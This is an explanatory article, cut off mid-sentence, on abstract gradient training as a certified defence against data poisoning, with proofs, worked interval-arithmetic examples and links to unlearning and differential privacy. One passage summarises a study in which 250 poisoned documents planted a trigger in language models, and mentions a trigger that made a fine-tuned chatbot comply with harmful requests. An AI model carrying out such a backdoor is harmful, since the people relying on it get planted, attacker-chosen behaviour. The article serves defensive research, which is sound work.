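# Certified defences against data poisoning: abstract gradient training and its use for poisoning, unlearning and differential privacy

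## What is data poisoning, and what would a proof of safety say?

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone adds or alters training examples to corrupt the model trained on them. Much training data comes from places that outsiders can write to, such as the public web or user uploads, and the datasets are far too large to check by hand. A certified defence provides a mathematical proof that no attack within stated limits could have changed some behaviour of the model, such as its answer on a particular input.

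Abstract gradient training (AGT) is one method for producing such proofs. Researchers at Imperial College London and partner institutions introduced it in 2024. At each training step, it computes a range that contains every value the model's parameters could have reached under any permitted change to the data. The same calculation helps answer two privacy questions: how a model's answers would change if some people withdrew their data, and how much those answers reveal about any one person in the training set.

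### How training works and how an attacker can use it

Supervised training starts from a dataset $\mathcal{D} = \{(x^{(i)}, y^{(i)})\}_{i=1}^{N}$ of $N$ examples, each of which pairs an input $x$ (the pixels of a scan, say) with a label $y$ (the diagnosis). The model is a function $f(x, \theta)$ whose behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers $\theta$, its parameters. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far a prediction lies from the label. Mini-batch gradient descent takes a small batch $\mathcal{B}$ of examples at a time and moves the parameters a short way in the direction that lowers the average loss on that batch:

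$$\theta^{(t)} = \theta^{(t-1)} - \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{|\mathcal{B}|} \sum_{i \in \mathcal{B}} g_i, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big(f(x^{(i)}, \theta^{(t-1)}),\, y^{(i)}\big)$$

Here $\theta^{(t)}$ stands for the parameters after step $t$, $|\mathcal{B}|$ is the number of examples in the batch, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the length of the step. The gradient $g_i$ lists how steeply the loss on example $i$ rises with each parameter, and the sum runs over the batch. $M(\mathcal{D})$ stands for the final parameters that the training procedure $M$ returns when run on the dataset $\mathcal{D}$.

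A poisoned example enters this formula as one term in one sum. That term shifts $\theta^{(t)}$, and the next step computes all its gradients, including those of clean examples, at the shifted parameters. One poisoned example can therefore change every later update.

*Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) sorts attacks by their goal, following an earlier survey by Tian and colleagues. An *untargeted* attack aims to make the model useless, for example by stopping training from converging. A *targeted* attack aims to cause wrong outputs on chosen inputs without affecting the others. In a *backdoor* attack, the attacker also tampers with inputs once the model is in use. The model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger, and then it fails in the way the attacker planned. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and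 colleagues, 2025), the fullest account of the method, gives the example of a lane detection system that misreads the road markings whenever a traffic cone is in view.

Each goal corresponds to a number $J(\theta)$ that the attacker wants to make as large as possible. On $k$ test examples, the three versions are

$$J_{\text{untargeted}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\big(f(x^{(i)},\theta), y^{(i)}\big)$$

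$$J_{\text{targeted}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x^{(i)},\theta) \notin S^{(i)}\big]$$

$$J_{\text{backdoor}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{1}\big[\exists\, x^* \in V(x^{(i)}) : f(x^*,\theta) \notin S^{(i)}\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so the second and third formulas are success rates. $S^{(i)}$ is the set of safe outputs for example $i$. It may contain only the true label, or it may also include wrong labels that count as safe errors. For example, it is safe for a car to mistake a lane marking for a person, but dangerous for it to mistake a person for a lane marking. $V(x)$ is the set of versions of $x$ that the attacker can produce by adding a trigger.

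A backdoor can require very few poisoned examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents mixed into the training text. Each poisoned document began like an ordinary one, continued with a trigger phrase and ended in several hundred random word fragments. The attack failed with 100 documents. With 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training data.

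The researchers chose gibberish, a crude goal, because it is easy to measure during training. The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data when the researchers fine-tuned a finished chatbot so that a trigger made it comply with harmful requests. That is a good reason to measure an attacker's strength in points rather than percentages, as the proofs below do by fixing a budget $n$, the largest number of training points that the attacker may touch.

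### What a certificate offers that a tested defence does not

Most defences respond to published attacks. One approach, for example, generates poisoned data with known attack strategies and trains a second classifier to recognise it, but an attacker may use a strategy that the classifier has not seen. In the 2024 paper, Sosnin and colleagues describe the result as an arms race, in which attackers work around the latest defence and defenders then patch against the latest attack. This process never establishes that a given model is safe, because a model that resists every known attack may still be vulnerable to a new one.

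A certificate proves that a property of the model would still hold whichever $n$ points the attacker picked and whatever they did to them within set limits. The defender assumes limits on the attacker's resources but does not need to predict the method. The certificate does not cover an attacker who exceeds those limits, and a proof may be unobtainable even for a model that is robust.

To make this precise, let $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})$ be the set of all datasets that the attacker could turn $\mathcal{D}$ into. This set is the *perturbation model*. The certification problem is to find the worst outcome over all of them:

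$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}}} \; J(\tilde{\theta}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tilde{\theta} = M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}), \;\; \tilde{\mathcal{D}} \in \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})$$

The tilde marks anything that the attacker may have influenced. $M$ stands for one training run, with its starting parameters, data order and settings held fixed. The attacker may know all of these and the data. Assuming such a well-informed attacker makes the guarantee somewhat more pessimistic, but the guarantee then doesn't depend on keeping anything secret.

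Brute force can solve the problem in tiny cases. For a toy dataset of 128 points in which the attacker may flip a single label, Sosnin and colleagues retrained the model for every possible flip. With exactly five flips, the same dataset has about 265 million poisoned versions. If the attacker can also shift the inputs by continuous amounts, there are infinitely many versions, so checking each one is impossible. AGT therefore computes an upper bound on the maximum damage. If the bound is $b$, no permitted dataset can cause damage greater than $b$. A bound far above the real maximum is still correct, but it is uninformative.

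### Three kinds of change to a dataset

A certificate means little until one knows what $\mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})$ contains. The 2025 paper on AGT works with three perturbation models.

**Bounded change.** The attacker picks up to $n$ examples and alters each of them slightly. With $\mathcal{I}$ for the set of chosen examples, the altered dataset must satisfy

$$\|\tilde{x}^{(i)} - x^{(i)}\|_p \le \epsilon \;\text{ and }\; \|\tilde{y}^{(i)} - y^{(i)}\|_q \le \nu \;\text{ for all } i \in \mathcal{I}, \qquad |\mathcal{I}| \le n$$

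and all other examples stay as they were. The feature limit $\epsilon$ caps how far an input may move and the label limit $\nu$ caps how far its label may move. The subscripts $p$ and $q$ say how to measure distance. With $p = \infty$, the usual choice, no single feature may move by more than $\epsilon$, so that an attacker with $\epsilon = 0.02$ can brighten or darken each pixel of an image by 2% of the full scale and no more. For class labels, setting $q = 0$ and $\nu = 1$ lets the attacker swap a label for any other.

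This describes someone who makes faint edits to pictures that a company will later collect. A clean-label attack is the special case $\nu = 0$, where the attacker alters only inputs and a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. Label flipping is the case $\epsilon = 0$, where only the labels change, as with a dishonest or careless annotator.

**Removal.** Up to $n$ examples disappear:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{D}} = \mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}, \qquad |\mathcal{S}| \le n$$

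This problem can arise without an attacker. Typically, a group of users asks a company to delete their records, and the company wants to know what a model trained without those records would have predicted.

**Substitution.** Up to $n$ examples disappear and equally many new ones, with any content at all, take their place:

$$\tilde{\mathcal{D}} = (\mathcal{D} \setminus \mathcal{S}) \cup \tilde{\mathcal{S}}, \qquad |\mathcal{S}| = |\tilde{\mathcal{S}}| \le n$$

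Substitution fits an attacker who can submit arbitrary data during data collection, for instance through fake accounts. It also fits the central comparison in differential privacy, where one person's record is replaced by another's. Sosnin and colleagues present substitution as the general case that includes bounded changes and removal. This is clearly right for bounded changes but slightly imprecise for removal as the formulas stand, because substitution keeps the dataset the same size and removal shrinks it.

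*A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) defines the attacker slightly differently, using four limits: how many training points they may corrupt, how far each input may move, how far each label may move, and how far the test input may move. The last limit allows the definition to cover backdoors. The attacker may replace examples but not insert or delete any. Rose and Oprea also observe that published defences usually report a single number for just one of these limits, although the limits interact. A model may withstand many small edits but only a few large ones, so a claim such as "robust to 50 poisoned points" is incomplete without the other limits.

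### Sound, complete, stable and correct

A certification method is *sound* if it never certifies a false property, and *complete* if it certifies every true one. Either is easy to achieve alone, since a method that certifies nothing is sound and one that certifies everything is complete. Achieving both takes a lot of computation, and AGT in its fast form gives up completeness. So if AGT fails to certify a prediction, an attack may exist, or the bounds may be too loose to rule one out.

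Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, claim the first method that is both sound and complete for certifying models trained by gradient descent against poisoning. The method is computationally demanding, and the experiments used models with a single linear layer and training sets of 80 to 320 points. On a set of 100 points, with an hour of computing per problem, the solver could prove that it had found the worst attack only for budgets of fewer than six flipped labels. For larger budgets, its bounds were still valid but not exact.

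AGT expresses its guarantees through the parameters. The *reachable set* contains every $\tilde{\theta} = M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})$ that training could produce on some permitted dataset. Computing it exactly is out of the question for all but the simplest models, so AGT computes *parameter bounds*, a larger set $\Theta$ that provably contains the reachable set. Two definitions follow for a test input $x$ with true label $y$, where $\theta$ denotes the parameters from the original run:

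- The prediction is *certified stable* if $f(x, \tilde{\theta}) = f(x, \theta)$ for every $\tilde{\theta} \in \Theta$.
- The prediction is *certified correct* if $f(x, \tilde{\theta}) = y$ for every $\tilde{\theta} \in \Theta$.

A certified correct prediction is always certified stable, but a certified stable prediction can be wrong. Suppose a model gives each retinal scan a score and reports disease when the score is above zero. One scan shows early disease, but its score is −1.2, so the model wrongly reports a healthy eye. Suppose also that the score stays between −1.9 and −0.5 for every parameter value in $\Theta$. The prediction is then certified stable, so no attacker within the budget could have changed it, and it would have been wrong even with clean data. Stability separates the effect of tampering from the model's ordinary mistakes. It is the right property for privacy and deletion,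 which concern whether the answer depends on somebody's data.

*Certified accuracy* is the share of test points whose predictions are certified correct. Suppose the model above classifies 92 of 100 scans correctly, and AGT certifies 80 of those 92 predictions. It also certifies that 5 of the 8 wrong predictions are stable. Certified accuracy is then 80%, although 85 predictions are certified stable. No attacker within the limits could have pushed accuracy on these scans below 80%. The true worst case may well be better, because some of the 12 uncertified correct predictions may be safe. A real attacker must also choose one poisoned dataset for all 100 scans, whereas the certificates allow a separate worst case for each.

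### The older problem of altered inputs

Much of this vocabulary comes from research on adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered slightly in order to fool a finished model. The certification problem there looks similar:

$$\max_{x^* \in V(x)} \; J\big(f(x^*, \theta)\big), \qquad \theta \text{ fixed}$$

Proving safety against poisoning is harder than proving that a finished model is safe against changes to its input. In a finished model, every parameter is known and only the input is uncertain, so a proof only has to bound one pass through the network, and good tools exist for this. Under poisoning, the parameters are uncertain too. Each layer then multiplies uncertain parameters by uncertain values from the previous layer, which is harder to bound than a product with one known factor. The proof also has to bound the gradients as well as the predictions at every training step,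 and each step starts with the uncertainty left by the previous ones.

Poisoning can also do more damage than altering a test input, because a change to the training data can shift every parameter and so affect every later prediction, not just one. Certifying against backdoors involves both problems, since the attacker alters the training data first and the test input later.

### Privacy and deletion as the same question

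Differential privacy is a standard for algorithms that publish something computed from personal data. Let $R$ be a randomised algorithm, and call two datasets $A$ and $B$ adjacent if they differ in one record. $R$ is $(\epsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for all adjacent $A$ and $B$ and every set $O$ of possible outputs,

$$\Pr[R(A) \in O] \;\le\; e^{\epsilon}\, \Pr[R(B) \in O] + \delta$$

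In plain words, whatever an observer sees would have been nearly as likely if any one person's record had been different, so the observer can learn little about that person from it. The privacy loss $\epsilon$ limits how much the likelihood can change. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, changing one record makes no outcome more than about 1.11 times as likely, and at $\epsilon = 2$ the factor can reach 7.4. The term $\delta$, normally tiny, allows a small probability that the guarantee fails.

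The letter $\epsilon$ stands for two unrelated quantities. In the poisoning literature it is the feature limit, a distance in the units of the input, and in differential privacy it is the privacy loss, a number in an exponent. A smaller feature limit means a weaker guarantee, because the proof covers fewer attacks, but a smaller privacy loss means a stronger one.

Differential privacy also requires more than a poisoning certificate does. The inequality must hold for all adjacent pairs of datasets, including ones nobody has collected, whereas a certificate covers one actual dataset and the permitted changes to it. Differential privacy also requires randomness, which an algorithm usually gets by adding noise in proportion to how far its answer could move when one record changes. A proof that the answer would not have moved can therefore help determine how much noise to add.

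Machine unlearning means removing the influence of particular training points from a trained model, for instance after a person invokes the right to be forgotten under European data protection law.

Poisoning, unlearning and differential privacy thus all require calculating how far a model's parameters, and therefore its predictions, could move if a few training points changed and training ran again from the same starting point. For poisoning, the changes are bounded edits or substitutions, and $n$ is the number of points the attacker can change. For unlearning, the changes are removals, and $n$ is the number of deletion requests. For differential privacy, the basic comparison substitutes a single record, although AGT also uses larger values of $n$ to calibrate noise. In each case, a set $\Theta$ that provably contains every possible result of training is enough to bound how far the prediction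 for any input could move, without retraining on any of the altered datasets.

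## How can one training run bound every model that altered data could produce?

There may be infinitely many permitted datasets, but each leads to a single list of final parameters. AGT encloses all these lists in one region of parameter space by running training once, with a range in place of each parameter. It then bounds the damage that any model in that region could do.

### From datasets to parameters

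Let $\Theta$ be any set that contains the reachable set, so that $M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}}) \in \Theta$ for every permitted dataset $\tilde{\mathcal{D}}$. Sosnin and colleagues prove that, for any objective $J$,

$$\max_{\tilde{\mathcal{D}} \in \mathcal{T}(\mathcal{D})} J\big(M(\tilde{\mathcal{D}})\big) \;\le\; \max_{\tilde{\theta} \in \Theta} J(\tilde{\theta})$$

To prove this, let $\mathcal{D}^\circ$ be a permitted dataset that does the most damage, and let $\theta^\circ = M(\mathcal{D}^\circ)$ be the parameters it produces. The left-hand side then equals $J(\theta^\circ)$. Since $\Theta$ contains every reachable parameter list, it contains $\theta^\circ$, so the right-hand side, which is the maximum of $J$ over $\Theta$, is at least $J(\theta^\circ)$.

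This argument holds whatever $J$ measures. Once $\Theta$ is known, the defender can use it to bound the average loss, the success rate of a targeted attack, or the model's answer to a query that arrives after training. Changing the budget $n$ or the perturbation model requires a new $\Theta$, because it changes which parameters training could reach.

The maximum of $J$ over $\Theta$ can be larger than the real maximum, because $\Theta$ may contain parameter values that no permitted dataset produces. Suppose training has only two possible outcomes, $(w_1, w_2) = (1, 0)$ and $(w_1, w_2) = (0, 1)$. The smallest box around both lets each weight range from 0 to 1, so it also contains $(1, 1)$. If the attacker wants $w_1 + w_2$ to be large, the real maximum is 1, but the maximum over the box is 2. A small maximum over $\Theta$ therefore proves safety, but we can't tell from a large one whether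 an attack could succeed. Sosnin and colleagues at one point call the two maximisations equivalent, but their theorem proves only that the maximum over $\Theta$ is at least as large as the real one.

### Running training on sets of parameters

The technique for finding $\Theta$ is abstract interpretation, which comes from the analysis of computer programs. The analyst runs the program on a description of a whole set of inputs, replacing each operation with one that takes descriptions and returns a description covering every possible result. The sign of a number is a very crude description, but it is enough to show that the product of two negative numbers is positive. A range such as "between 0.9 and 1.1" gives more information and takes little more work.

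In AGT, the program is the training run. The exact set of parameters that training could have reached after $t$ steps has a complicated shape, because it depends on every earlier batch and every earlier change to the data. The fast version of AGT replaces this shape with a box, which has a lower limit $\theta_L$ and an upper limit $\theta_U$ for each parameter. More precise shapes exist, but they take much more computation. The ordinary model trains in the same loop, so the run produces both a usable model and a box containing all the parameters that training could have reached.

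Each step of the loop has three parts. AGT first bounds every example's gradient $g_i$ over all parameter values in the current box. The aggregation step then combines these ranges into limits $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$ on the batch's average gradient, allowing for up to $n$ altered points. Finally, the box moves:

$$\theta_L^{(t)} = \theta_L^{(t-1)} - \alpha\,\Delta_U, \qquad \theta_U^{(t)} = \theta_U^{(t-1)} - \alpha\,\Delta_L$$

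Gradient descent subtracts the gradient, so a parameter's new value is smallest when its old value is smallest and the gradient is largest. The lower parameter limit therefore uses the upper gradient limit.

A proof by induction shows that the box contains the reachable set after every step. Before training, every run has the same starting parameters $\theta^{(0)}$, so a box of width zero at that point contains them all. Now suppose the box is valid after step $t-1$, and pick any permitted dataset. The parameters $\tilde{\theta}^{(t-1)}$ that training on this dataset has reached lie in the box. The average gradient $\tilde{\Delta}$ of its next batch lies between $\Delta_L$ and $\Delta_U$, because those limits cover every permitted batch and every parameter value in the box. The new parameters are $\tilde{\theta}^{(t-1)} - \alpha\tilde{\Delta}$, and so

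$$\theta_L^{(t-1)} - \alpha\,\Delta_U \;\le\; \tilde{\theta}^{(t-1)} - \alpha\,\tilde{\Delta} \;\le\; \theta_U^{(t-1)} - \alpha\,\Delta_L$$

holds for each parameter. These outer values are exactly the limits of the new box, so it is valid too. After the last step $T$, the box $\Theta = [\theta_L^{(T)}, \theta_U^{(T)}]$ contains every model that training could have produced.

The argument works with any valid gradient limits, however loose, so a better way of bounding gradients can replace a worse one without changing the proof. The argument also relies on fixed starting parameters, data order and training settings, but wider ranges could relax these conditions. For example, Sosnin and colleagues (2024) note that taking the limits over the whole dataset at every step, instead of over one batch, removes the need for a fixed order. This requires more computation and gives weaker guarantees.

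Both papers say that the same approach covers other gradient-based optimisers, such as Adam, which adapts the step length for each parameter, but they work out the details only for plain gradient descent.

### Interval arithmetic

Interval arithmetic is ordinary arithmetic with a lower and an upper limit in place of each number. The rules for addition, subtraction and multiplication are

$$[a, b] + [c, d] = [a + c,\; b + d]$$

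$$[a, b] - [c, d] = [a - d,\; b - c]$$

$$[a, b] \times [c, d] = [\min(ac, ad, bc, bd),\; \max(ac, ad, bc, bd)]$$

Multiplying two ranges requires all four products of their limits, because a negative factor reverses the order of the limits. For a function that never decreases, applying it to each end of the range is enough. AGT does not need division, which would be a problem if the divisor's range contained zero.

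A neural network consists mostly of matrix products, and known algorithms enclose the product of two interval matrices at no more than four times the cost of an ordinary product. Interval bound propagation (IBP) means carrying such ranges through a network layer by layer. In a feed-forward network, layer $k$ computes

$$\hat{z}^{(k)} = W^{(k)} z^{(k-1)} + b^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k)} = \sigma\big(\hat{z}^{(k)}\big)$$

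where $W^{(k)}$ and $b^{(k)}$ are the layer's weights and biases, $z^{(0)}$ is the input, and $\sigma$ is the activation function. The papers use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network's output is the last $\hat{z}$. In AGT, $W^{(k)}$ and $b^{(k)}$ are ranges too.

### One training example, step by step

Consider a network with two weights and no biases,

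$$f(x) = w_2 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x)$$

and a single training example with $x = 1$ and $y = 1$. The loss is the squared error $(f(x) - y)^2$. Suppose earlier steps have left $w_1$ in $[0.9, 1.1]$ and $w_2$ in $[0.4, 0.6]$.

In the forward pass, the product $w_1 x$ lies in $[0.9, 1.1]$. That range is entirely positive, so the ReLU leaves it unchanged. Multiplying by the range of $w_2$ gives an output between $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$ and $0.6 \times 1.1 = 0.66$.

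The gradient of the squared error with respect to the output is $2(f - y)$. With $y = 1$, it lies between $2(0.36 - 1) = -1.28$ and $2(0.66 - 1) = -0.68$. This range is entirely negative, so raising the output would lower the loss for any weights in the box.

**The backward pass.** Backpropagation carries this derivative from the output back to the weights. Write $d^{(k)}$ for the derivative of the loss with respect to $\hat{z}^{(k)}$, which is also the gradient for the biases of layer $k$. The gradient $G^{(k)}$ for the layer's weights and the derivative for the layer before it are

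$$G^{(k)} = d^{(k)} \big(z^{(k-1)}\big)^{\top}, \qquad d^{(k-1)} = \sigma'\big(\hat{z}^{(k-1)}\big) \circ \Big(\big(W^{(k)}\big)^{\top} d^{(k)}\Big)$$

where $\circ$ multiplies entry by entry. AGT evaluates them with intervals, reusing the ranges from the forward pass. The slope $\sigma'$ of the ReLU is 1 if its input is certainly positive and 0 if its input is certainly negative. If the input's range includes both signs, the slope is the whole range $[0, 1]$.

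In the example, the gradient for $w_2$ is the loss gradient times the second layer's input, which is $[-1.28, -0.68] \times [0.9, 1.1]$. The four products of their endpoints are $-1.152$, $-1.408$, $-0.612$ and $-0.748$, so the interval is $[-1.408, -0.612]$.

The true range is narrower. The gradient is $2(w_1 w_2 - 1)\,w_1$, which runs from $-1.232$ (at $w_1 = 1.1$, $w_2 = 0.4$) to $-0.748$ (at $w_1 = 1.1$, $w_2 = 0.6$) over all weights in the box. This range is 0.484 wide, compared with 0.796 for the interval.

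The difference arises because $w_1$ appears twice in the formula, and interval arithmetic does not track which weights produced an interval. To reach $-1.408$, $w_1$ would have to be 0.9 when the network computes its output and 1.1 when backpropagation multiplies by the value entering the second layer, but no single network has both values. A simpler example is $w - w$, which is always zero, although interval subtraction for $w$ in $[0.9, 1.1]$ gives $[-0.2, 0.2]$. The forward-pass bounds in the example are exact because each weight appears only once.

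The gradient for $w_1$ has the same problem with $w_2$, which affects the output and also carries the derivative back to the first layer. Interval arithmetic gives $[0.4, 0.6] \times [-1.28, -0.68] = [-0.768, -0.272]$, and multiplying by the ReLU's slope of 1 and by $x = 1$ leaves this unchanged. The true range is about $[-0.556, -0.408]$, less than a third as wide. Its lowest value occurs at $w_2 \approx 0.556$, inside the range of $w_2$, so checking only the extreme values of each weight would miss it and would not give a valid bound.

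**The parameter update.** Suppose the batch contains only this example, nobody has altered it, and the learning rate is $\alpha = 0.1$. There are then no other gradients to combine, so the new limits for $w_2$ are $0.4 + 0.1 \times 0.612 = 0.461$ and $0.6 + 0.1 \times 1.408 = 0.741$. The table compares the intervals with the exact ranges over all pairs of starting weights in the box.

| Quantity | Interval | True range |
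|---|---|---|
| Output before the step | [0.360, 0.660] | [0.360, 0.660] |
| Loss gradient | [−1.280, −0.680] | [−1.280, −0.680] |
| Gradient for $w_2$ | [−1.408, −0.612] | [−1.232, −0.748] |
| Gradient for $w_1$ | [−0.768, −0.272] | [−0.556, −0.408] |
| New $w_2$ | [0.461, 0.741] | [0.515, 0.683] |
| New $w_1$ | [0.927, 1.177] | [0.951, 1.145] |
| Output after the step | [0.428, 0.872] | [0.490, 0.770] |

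Subtracting the lower gradient limit from the lower parameter limit, and the upper from the upper, would break the guarantee. The new range for $w_2$ would be $[0.541, 0.661]$, but a model that starts at $w_1 = 0.9$ and $w_2 = 0.4$ moves to $w_2 = 0.515$, which is outside that range.

The correct rule can overestimate a parameter's range. The new width of each range equals the old width plus $\alpha$ times the width of the gradient's range, so a range can never narrow. In this step, the true range of $w_2$ does narrow, from 0.2 to about 0.17. Low values of $w_2$ give a worse prediction, so they receive a larger correction, which moves them closer to the high values. The rule doesn't account for this because it treats the old parameter and its gradient as unrelated.

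**An altered example.** If the attacker may also change the input by up to $\epsilon = 0.1$, then $x$ becomes the range $[0.9, 1.1]$. The same calculation gives an output in $[0.324, 0.726]$ and a gradient for $w_2$ in $[-1.636, -0.444]$, about one and a half times as wide as before. Under bounded change, AGT does the calculation twice for every example in the batch, once as if the example were clean and once as if it were altered, because the attacker can alter only $n$ of them. For removal and substitution it needs only the clean version. If the attacker's limit uses a distance other than the largest change to any one feature, AGT encloses the permitted inputs in a box, which keeps the bounds valid but makes them looser.

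### Classification and flipped labels

Classifiers usually train with the cross-entropy loss. The network gives each class a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the scores $\hat{y}_i$ into probabilities $p_i$ that add up to 1. The probability of a class rises with its own score and falls with the scores of the others. The lower limit therefore combines the class's lowest score with the others' highest scores, and the upper limit does the reverse:

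$$p_i \in \left[\frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \exp\big(\hat{y}_j^U - \hat{y}_i^L\big)},\;\; \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \ne i} \exp\big(\hat{y}_j^L - \hat{y}_i^U\big)}\right]$$

The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is $p - y$, where $y$ is a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 for all the others.

Suppose a retinal scan's score for "disease" lies in $[1, 2]$ and its score for "healthy" lies in $[0, 0.5]$. The probability of disease is then between 0.622 and 0.881. If the label is "disease" and nobody can have changed it, the gradient for the disease score lies in $[-0.378, -0.119]$, and the update will push that score up. If the attacker may flip the label, the interval for the label entry becomes $[0, 1]$ and the gradient lies in $[-0.378, 0.881]$, so the update could push the score up or down.

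A possible flip always widens this range by 1, which is a lot for a quantity that lies between −1 and 1. In a small two-dimensional test by Sosnin and colleagues, allowing five flipped labels loosened the bounds about as much as allowing 200 altered inputs. In regression, where the label can move only a little, altered labels loosen the bounds less than equally large changes to the inputs. The label enters only the backward pass, whereas an altered input widens the ranges in both passes, which makes a large difference in deep networks.

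The softmax formula also shows how repeating a quantity can loosen the bounds. In the 2024 paper's version, the sum includes the class whose probability is being bounded, so the formula subtracts the range of that class's score from itself. For the scan above, this gives a probability between 0.301 and 1.987. These limits are valid but nearly useless, since no probability exceeds 1. The 2025 version replaces that class's term in the sum with its exact value, 1.

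### From parameter bounds to a certificate

Certifying a prediction takes one more forward pass on the test input, with the final box in place of the weights, which gives a range for each output. In the two-weight example, suppose the prediction is "yes" when the output exceeds 0.4. After the update, the output is at least 0.428 for every parameter value in the box, so the prediction is certified stable.

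With a threshold of 0.45, the certificate fails because the computed range extends below the threshold. The answer is still safe, since the true output never falls below 0.490. With a threshold of 0.5, some weights covered by the calculation do change the answer, but we don't know whether any permitted dataset leads to those weights.

With several classes, the prediction $c$ is certified stable if its lowest possible score is at least as high as the highest possible score of every other class:

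$$\hat{y}_c^L \ge \hat{y}_j^U \quad \text{for all } j \ne c$$

When this fails, the ranges may still be informative. Suppose a driving system's score lies in $[2.0, 3.1]$ for "person", in $[1.8, 2.6]$ for "cyclist" and in $[-0.5, 0.9]$ for "lane marking". An attacker might be able to change the prediction from "person" to "cyclist", but cannot change it to "lane marking". If the safe set contains both "person" and "cyclist", the system is certified against dangerous errors even though its prediction may change.

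For a backdoor attack, the test input is also a range in this last pass, so the proof covers every permitted trigger. For regression, the worst squared error occurs at the end of the output range farther from the label. With a label of 1 and an output in $[0.428, 0.872]$, the squared error is at most 0.328.

For a whole test set, the simplest procedure bounds each example on its own and averages the results, as certified accuracy does. With $h_i(\theta)$ for the damage on test example $i$, this is valid because

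$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta} \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} h_i(\theta) \;\le\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \max_{\theta \in \Theta} h_i(\theta)$$

Bounding all the examples together gives tighter results but takes more computation.

### What the bounds cost to compute

In theory, IBP takes about four times as much computation as an ordinary forward and backward pass. That factor doesn't grow with the network, because for a batch of $b$ examples and $m$ layers of $w$ neurons each, the work grows as $b m w^2$ both with and without the bounds. CROWN, which bounds the forward pass more tightly, raises this to $b m^2 w^3$, which is much more computation for wide networks. Combining the gradients adds work proportional to the batch size for each parameter, which graphics processors can do in parallel.

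In the 2024 paper, Sosnin and colleagues put the running time at typically less than twice that of standard training. They measured the time per training step on a server with two graphics processors:

| Task | Examples per batch | Ordinary training (seconds) | AGT (seconds) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household electricity use | 10,000 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 2.1 |
| Handwritten digits | 60,000 | 1.1 | 1.6 | 1.5 |
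| Retinal scans | 6,000 | 0.10 | 0.96 | 9.6 |
| Steering angles | 10,000 | 42 | 53 | 1.3 |

Two of the four tasks fit that description, one narrowly misses it, and the retinal task is far outside it. The type of attack may explain part of the difference in slowdown. In the steering task, the attacker could change only labels and training updated only the last layers, so the earlier layers could use ordinary numbers. The retinal task also allowed altered images, which turn every layer's values into ranges. Even a tenfold slowdown is small compared with retraining on each possible dataset, but "less than twice" is too optimistic as a general rule.

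These figures are for one setting of the attacker's limits. To see how the guarantee changes with the budget $n$, a defender has to compute a separate box for each value. If the last pass uses IBP, answering a query with a certificate takes roughly four times as much computation as answering it without one.

### From the 2024 preprints to the 2026 journal paper

AGT combined several existing techniques. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues used IBP to train networks that withstand altered inputs. In 2020, Wicker and colleagues extended such bounds to uncertain weights in Bayesian neural networks, which have a probability distribution over their weights. In 2022, Wicker and other colleagues bounded a network's gradients with respect to its internal values to make explanations of its predictions more reliable. AGT added bounds on the gradients used in training, which are taken with respect to the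 weights, and carried these bounds from each training step to the next.

The method first appeared in two preprints in June 2024: one by Sosnin and colleagues on poisoning, which later passed peer review, and a companion led by Wicker on differentially private prediction. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz published closely related work the same year. Sosnin and colleagues, a rival group, regard that work as a special case of their own framework because it limits how much an attacker can change each training example but not how many examples the attacker can change. The difference matters in practice because an attacker often controls only a few examples.

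In 2025, Sosnin and colleagues brought poisoning, deletion and privacy into one framework and added slower methods that compute tighter bounds by solving optimisation problems. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* published their account in 2026.

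## Why are the bounds loose, and how much can they be tightened?

Interval arithmetic makes the bounds at each training step somewhat too wide, and the excess compounds because each step starts from the previous step's bounds. Researchers have tried to reduce it by bounding each step more tightly, and by using an optimisation solver to bound many steps together while accounting for how the quantities depend on each other. Solvers can remove almost all of the looseness, but so far only for very small models.

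### How the excess grows during training

A model with one parameter shows how fast this happens. Let the prediction be $w$ itself, let every label be 1, and train with squared error, a learning rate of 0.1 and batches of 100 examples. The attacker may shift one label per batch by up to 0.5 in either direction, so the batch's average label $\bar{y}$ has a range 0.01 wide. The average gradient is $2(w - \bar{y})$. If AGT's range for $w$ has width $W_t$ after step $t$, then

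$$W_t = W_{t-1} + 0.1\,(2W_{t-1} + 0.02) = 1.2\,W_{t-1} + 0.002$$

Actual training computes $w_t = 0.8\,w_{t-1} + 0.2\,\bar{y}$, so the width $R_t$ of the true range follows

$$R_t = 0.8\,R_{t-1} + 0.002$$

Each step of gradient descent multiplies the gap between runs with different starting values of $w$ by 0.8, but the interval calculation multiplies it by 1.2.

| Steps | Width of AGT's range | Width of the true range |
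|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.052 | 0.009 |
| 20 | 0.373 | 0.010 |
| 50 | 91 | 0.010 |

After 50 steps the bounds are useless, although no permitted attack can move $w$ by more than 0.005.

For a batch of $b$ examples and a learning rate $\alpha$, the interval width in this example is

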